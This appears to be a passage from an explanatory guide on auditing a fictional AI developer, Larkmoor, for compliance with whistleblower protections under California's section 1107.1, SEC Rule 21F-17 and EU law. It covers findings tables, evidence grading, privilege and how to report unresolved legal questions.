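"Unresolved" here means that the auditor has the facts but the law is unsettled, which earlier examples called a legal risk.

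| Clause | Section 1107.1(a) | Section 1107.1(b) | Rule 21F-17 | EU no-waiver rule (Dublin staff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 confidentiality agreement, signed before 2026 | Unresolved | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The same agreement, signed in February 2026 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 2026 offer letter | Fail | Unresolved | Pass | Fail |
| 2026 separation agreement: notice before reporting | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
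| 2026 separation agreement: waiver of awards | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The 2023 agreement has two rows because its result depends on when a copy was signed. Larkmoor signed the 190 older copies before section 1107.1 existed, so they pass subdivision (b), which forbids only entering into a contract. Subdivision (a) also forbids enforcing one, and it is unsettled whether Larkmoor enforces an old agreement just by expecting staff to obey it. Larkmoor has no timing defense for the copy signed in February 2026, or for any copy under the securities rule, which is older than all these documents.

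Even if the older copies pass under subdivision (b), section 1102.5's ban on policies that silence employees might still apply to them, because every new employee signs the form.

The offer letter's status under subdivision (b) is unresolved because the letter says "government agency", while Section 1102.5 also protects testimony to any public body holding a hearing or inquiry. A state legislative committee is a public body, but few people would call it an agency, so an engineer invited to testify before one can't tell whether the letter lets her. Adding "or any other public body" to the letter would solve the problem.

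The separation agreement's notice requirement fails every test because it delays each report by two weeks and reveals to the company who is making it. The award waiver fails only the securities rule. It passes the other tests because it neither prevents nor punishes a report.

In the last column, "fail" means that the clause would limit a right that no agreement can limit under Article 24 of the European Union's Directive. The offer letter fails because it never allows an employee to go public. Article 24 also applies to arbitration agreements signed before a dispute. A reviewer who checks only confidentiality terms could easily miss a clause that sends every employment dispute to a private arbitrator.

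### Why the offer letter passes one law and fails another

Every securities violation is a violation of law, so the letter's exception covers everything that Rule 21F-17 protects. The word "possible" matters because without it an employee might think she had to be certain. The letter also requires no permission or notice, and it doesn't take away awards.

Section 1107.1(a) protects reports of TFAIA violations and reports of catastrophic dangers. The exception covers the former but may not cover the latter. Suppose that during a test, a new Larkmoor model gives expert help with making a nerve agent. Larkmoor's safety framework requires a committee to consider such a result before release. The committee meets, records its reasons and approves the release, and Larkmoor describes the test accurately in its transparency report. Larkmoor has followed its framework and misled nobody, so it doesn't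 appear to have violated the TFAIA. The evaluator who ran the test may still have reasonable cause to believe that the release puts thousands of people in danger.

Larkmoor may not have to tell the state about the danger. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't require companies to report a catastrophic danger to the Office of Emergency Services. Companies must report critical safety incidents, but a worrying test result usually isn't one. The evaluator's report might therefore be the only warning the Attorney General receives.

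The evaluator can't name a law that Larkmoor has broken, so under her offer letter she would breach her contract by telling the Attorney General. The letter passes six of the eight statements that test an agreement against subdivision (a). It allows reports of TFAIA violations to the Attorney General and to federal authorities, and it doesn't restrict reports inside the company. It fails the two statements about telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a danger that breaks no law.

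Section 1107.1 protects the evaluator without requiring her to identify a violation. Larkmoor could argue that a release this dangerous must break some law, perhaps the general law of negligence, and it might be right, but she would need a lawyer to find out. LawAI also observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. Her report might therefore achieve little, but that is a weakness in SB 53 and doesn't excuse the letter.

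Larkmoor can fix this failure by changing "possible violations of law" to "possible violations of law or dangers to safety".

### One finding in full

No published audit standard appears to cover section 1107.1, so the auditor has to borrow one. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets rules for auditing American government programmes in *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), often called the Yellow Book, which applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. A private auditor doesn't have to use it but can adopt its form for findings and say so in the report. The main international alternative is ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which auditors may use for other kinds of audit if they consider what special competence the work needs.

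GAO's *Requirements*, an online chapter of the Yellow Book, divides a finding into four elements: the criterion, the condition (what the auditor found), the cause of any difference between the two, and the effect of that difference. Adding the evidence as a separate item makes the finding easier to check. Under ISO 19011, the terms for a finding against a legal requirement are "compliance" and "non-compliance".

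| Element | Finding: the 2026 offer letter |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Under section 1107.1(a), a frontier developer must not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. |
| Condition | Non-compliance. In 2026 Larkmoor signed offer letters with 25 covered employees. The letters forbid them to disclose confidential information outside the company, except to report possible violations of law to a government agency. |
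| Evidence | All 25 signed letters, which the auditor opened in the electronic signing system. A payroll list of new staff, which the auditor matched to the letters. Interviews with 10 of the 25. |
| Cause | Larkmoor copied the exception from a form that its lawyers wrote for Rule 21F-17, and nobody compared it with section 1107.1. The head of employment law said this in an interview. Larkmoor withheld the drafting memos as privileged, so the auditor could not confirm it. |
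| Effect | A covered employee who told either authority about a danger that breaks no law would breach the letter. Seven of the 10 interviewees understood it that way. The auditor does not know whether anyone has stayed silent because of it. Larkmoor risks a lawsuit, an injunction and an order to pay attorney's fees. |

Knowing why Larkmoor's exception has this wording helps the auditor decide which other documents to check. If Larkmoor copied the exception from a securities form, its share plans and internal investigation forms may contain the same words.

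According to GAO, a recommendation works best if it is specific and measurable and goes to someone with the authority to act on it. "Larkmoor should improve its whistleblower language" meets none of these conditions. A better version is: "By 28 February 2027, the general counsel should sign an amendment with each of the 25 employees that extends the exception to any danger to safety." Another auditor could check this in March by counting the signed amendments.

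Larkmoor replies that it would never enforce the letter against someone who reported a danger. The report should include this reply, along with the auditor's answer that subdivision (a) forbids entering into such a contract as well as enforcing it. Under ISO 19011, auditors should likewise report disagreements they can't settle with the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, recommends giving companies a chance to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions. The auditor should change the number to 24 if Larkmoor shows that one of the 25 was never a covered employee, but should refuse a request to replace "non-compliance" with "opportunity for improvement".

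### Grading the evidence

GAO explains which kinds of evidence are generally more reliable, though it doesn't grade them. What auditors inspect themselves is better than what they learn indirectly, and original documents are better than copies. An unbiased, knowledgeable outsider is a better source than the company's management. People who can speak freely give better testimony than people who may feel intimidated. Applied to Larkmoor, these comparisons suggest four grades, from weakest to strongest.

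| Grade | Evidence at Larkmoor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Company statement | An email from the head of HR saying that nobody has signed the 2023 form since 31 December 2025 | Whether it is true |
| 2. Template | The offer letter in HR's files, with its version date | Who signed it, and whether anyone negotiated changes |
| 3. Signed document | The 25 letters in the signing system | Whether other signed agreements are missing, and how staff understand the letters |
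| 4. Independent test | The match with an outside payroll provider's list; interviews without managers present | What the staff whom the auditor did not interview believe |

The independent test found an error in the company's statement. The payroll list showed that 26 covered employees had joined in 2026, but the auditor had only 25 offer letters. The missing letter belonged to the engineer who in February had signed the 2023 form. GAO expects auditors to ask what officials did to make sure their information was reliable. The head of HR had checked that the old form was no longer in the template library but hadn't searched the signed agreements.

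A higher grade of evidence isn't better for every purpose. The signed letter is the best evidence of what Larkmoor and the employee agreed, and nothing said in an interview can change its terms. Interviews are better evidence of whether the letter discourages people from reporting dangers. If the auditor chose the 10 interviewees at random, the 95% confidence interval for how many of the 25 signers would say they weren't free to report a danger is 11 to 22. A single signed letter is enough for non-compliance, so the finding doesn't depend on that estimate.

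An auditor's trust in a company's statement should also depend on whom the statement helps. If the head of HR writes that every new employee signs the offer letter, the auditor can give that considerable weight, because it counts against Larkmoor. The statement that nobody had signed the old form helped Larkmoor, so it needed checking.

Adding documents doesn't always strengthen the evidence. Larkmoor could produce 2,400 signed acknowledgements of its code of conduct, but an auditor couldn't learn from them what the offer letter forbids.

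### Reporting an unresolved legal question

An auditor can record a failure without ruling that the company broke the law. Under GAO's standards, auditors report non-compliance if the evidence shows that it has occurred or is "likely to have occurred", though a court may have to make the final decision. They may ask their own lawyers which laws matter, how to test for compliance and how to evaluate the results. They should also check that any outside specialist they use is independent, which rules out the law firm that drafted Larkmoor's letters.

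For the 190 older agreements, the auditor can't say that non-compliance is likely, because the facts are clear but the law isn't. The report should keep the two apart:

Larkmoor signed this agreement with 190 covered employees before 1 January 2026, and it remains in force. It forbids reports that section 1107.1(a) protects. The section bans making, adopting, enforcing or entering into such a contract, but it does not state whether leaving an older contract in place counts as enforcing it. Larkmoor believes it does not. The auditor found no court decision on the point and takes no position. If it does count, Larkmoor is out of compliance for all 190 employees. A signed amendment permitting the protected reports would remove the question.

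This passage gives the directors what they need to decide without predicting what a court would do. If they want a prediction, they should ask a lawyer, and the auditor can attach the answer under the lawyer's name. The auditor should avoid phrases such as "technically compliant" and "appears lawful", because readers will read them as legal opinions.

Any summary should also list unresolved results separately. The results table has 13 failures, five passes and two unresolved results. If Larkmoor reported "13 failures out of 20" to its directors, they would probably assume the other seven were passes.

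### Privilege and restricted access

Larkmoor relies on attorney-client privilege to withhold 14 documents. Nine are memos about drafting the offer letter. The other five concern a former engineer who had signed the 2023 agreement and wrote to a federal agency in June 2026.

A refusal of this kind isn't a sign of guilt, because Larkmoor may lose the right to keep a privileged memo secret in a later lawsuit if it shows the memo to an outside auditor. But privilege doesn't cover the signed agreement or a warning letter that Larkmoor sent to the engineer, even if a lawyer handled them, because neither is a confidential communication with a lawyer. The auditor can ask for both, and for a list of the withheld documents with the date, author, recipients and general subject of each.

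The nine drafting memos could change the "cause" line of the finding but not the result, because subdivision (a) doesn't require intent. The other five could change the result for the engineer. If Larkmoor threatened him for making a protected report, it enforced the 2023 agreement after section 1107.1 took effect, and his result would change from "unresolved" to "fail". The auditor should ask both Larkmoor and the engineer for every letter the company sent him.

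If neither provides an answer, the report has to record the gap. GAO requires auditors to report significant limits on their work, including refusals and excessive delays in giving access to records or people. A general remark that "some documents were unavailable" wouldn't help a reader. It is more useful to name the criterion that the gap affects:

> Larkmoor withheld five documents about a former employee's contact with a federal agency. The auditor therefore does not have enough evidence to conclude whether Larkmoor has enforced the 2023 agreement since 1 January 2026.

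Some documents, such as the results of a weapons test, are sensitive but not privileged. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team read such material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The auditors should read that agreement as carefully as Larkmoor's forms, because SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't protect outside auditors. They should ask for an exception that lets them report dangers to the authorities.

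Larkmoor might also commission the whole audit through its lawyers to make the report privileged. That could make its staff more candid, but the company probably couldn't keep the report secret and also use it in court to prove that it had taken reasonable steps to comply. Before starting, the auditor should settle whether the report will be privileged, since that determines who may read it.

### If the auditor receives only templates

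Suppose Larkmoor provides the three blank forms and nothing else. The wording is the same, but the auditor can conclude much less.

| Document | Result under section 1107.1(a) with signed copies | Result with templates only |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 confidentiality agreement | Unresolved for 190 people, failure for one | Unresolved; the February 2026 copy stays hidden |
| 2026 offer letter | Failure for 25 people | Failure if a covered employee has signed it |
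| 2026 separation agreement | Failure for seven people | Failure if a covered employee has signed it |

Subdivision (b) applies only when the developer enters into a contract, so a blank form can't breach it. Under subdivision (a), Larkmoor arguably "made" the two newer forms when it wrote them, but a contract that nobody has signed doesn't prevent anyone from reporting. The auditor's conclusion therefore has to be conditional:

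All three forms would fail section 1107.1(a) if a covered employee signed them on or after 1 January 2026. The auditor saw no signed agreements and does not know whether any covered employee has signed one of the forms since that date.

If Larkmoor stated in writing that every new employee signs the offer letter, the auditor could report that non-compliance is likely. No company statement would be enough to pass the 2023 form, because the auditor would have no way to find the engineer who signed that form in February.

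Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers' safety and security practices. The levels don't cover employment paperwork, but the lowest two are a rough guide here. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can't detect gaps between its documents and its practice. A review of templates has the same weakness. At the next level, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, such as records and staff interviews, and can find such gaps in the areas they examine. The review of Larkmoor's signed agreements is closer to this second level.

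Even the fuller review might not expose deliberate deception. If Larkmoor had deleted the February agreement, the payroll list would still include the newly hired engineer, but there would be no contract on file for her. The auditor would need her own copy to learn what she had signed.

Readers may assume that the Larkmoor report covers more than it does. GAO tells auditors to state what they did not examine if readers could otherwise misunderstand the scope. The auditor should therefore state that they tested three documents and did not test share plans, spoken instructions or the treatment of whistleblowers. They should also give the version date of each form, because the conclusion about a form won't apply to people who sign its replacement.
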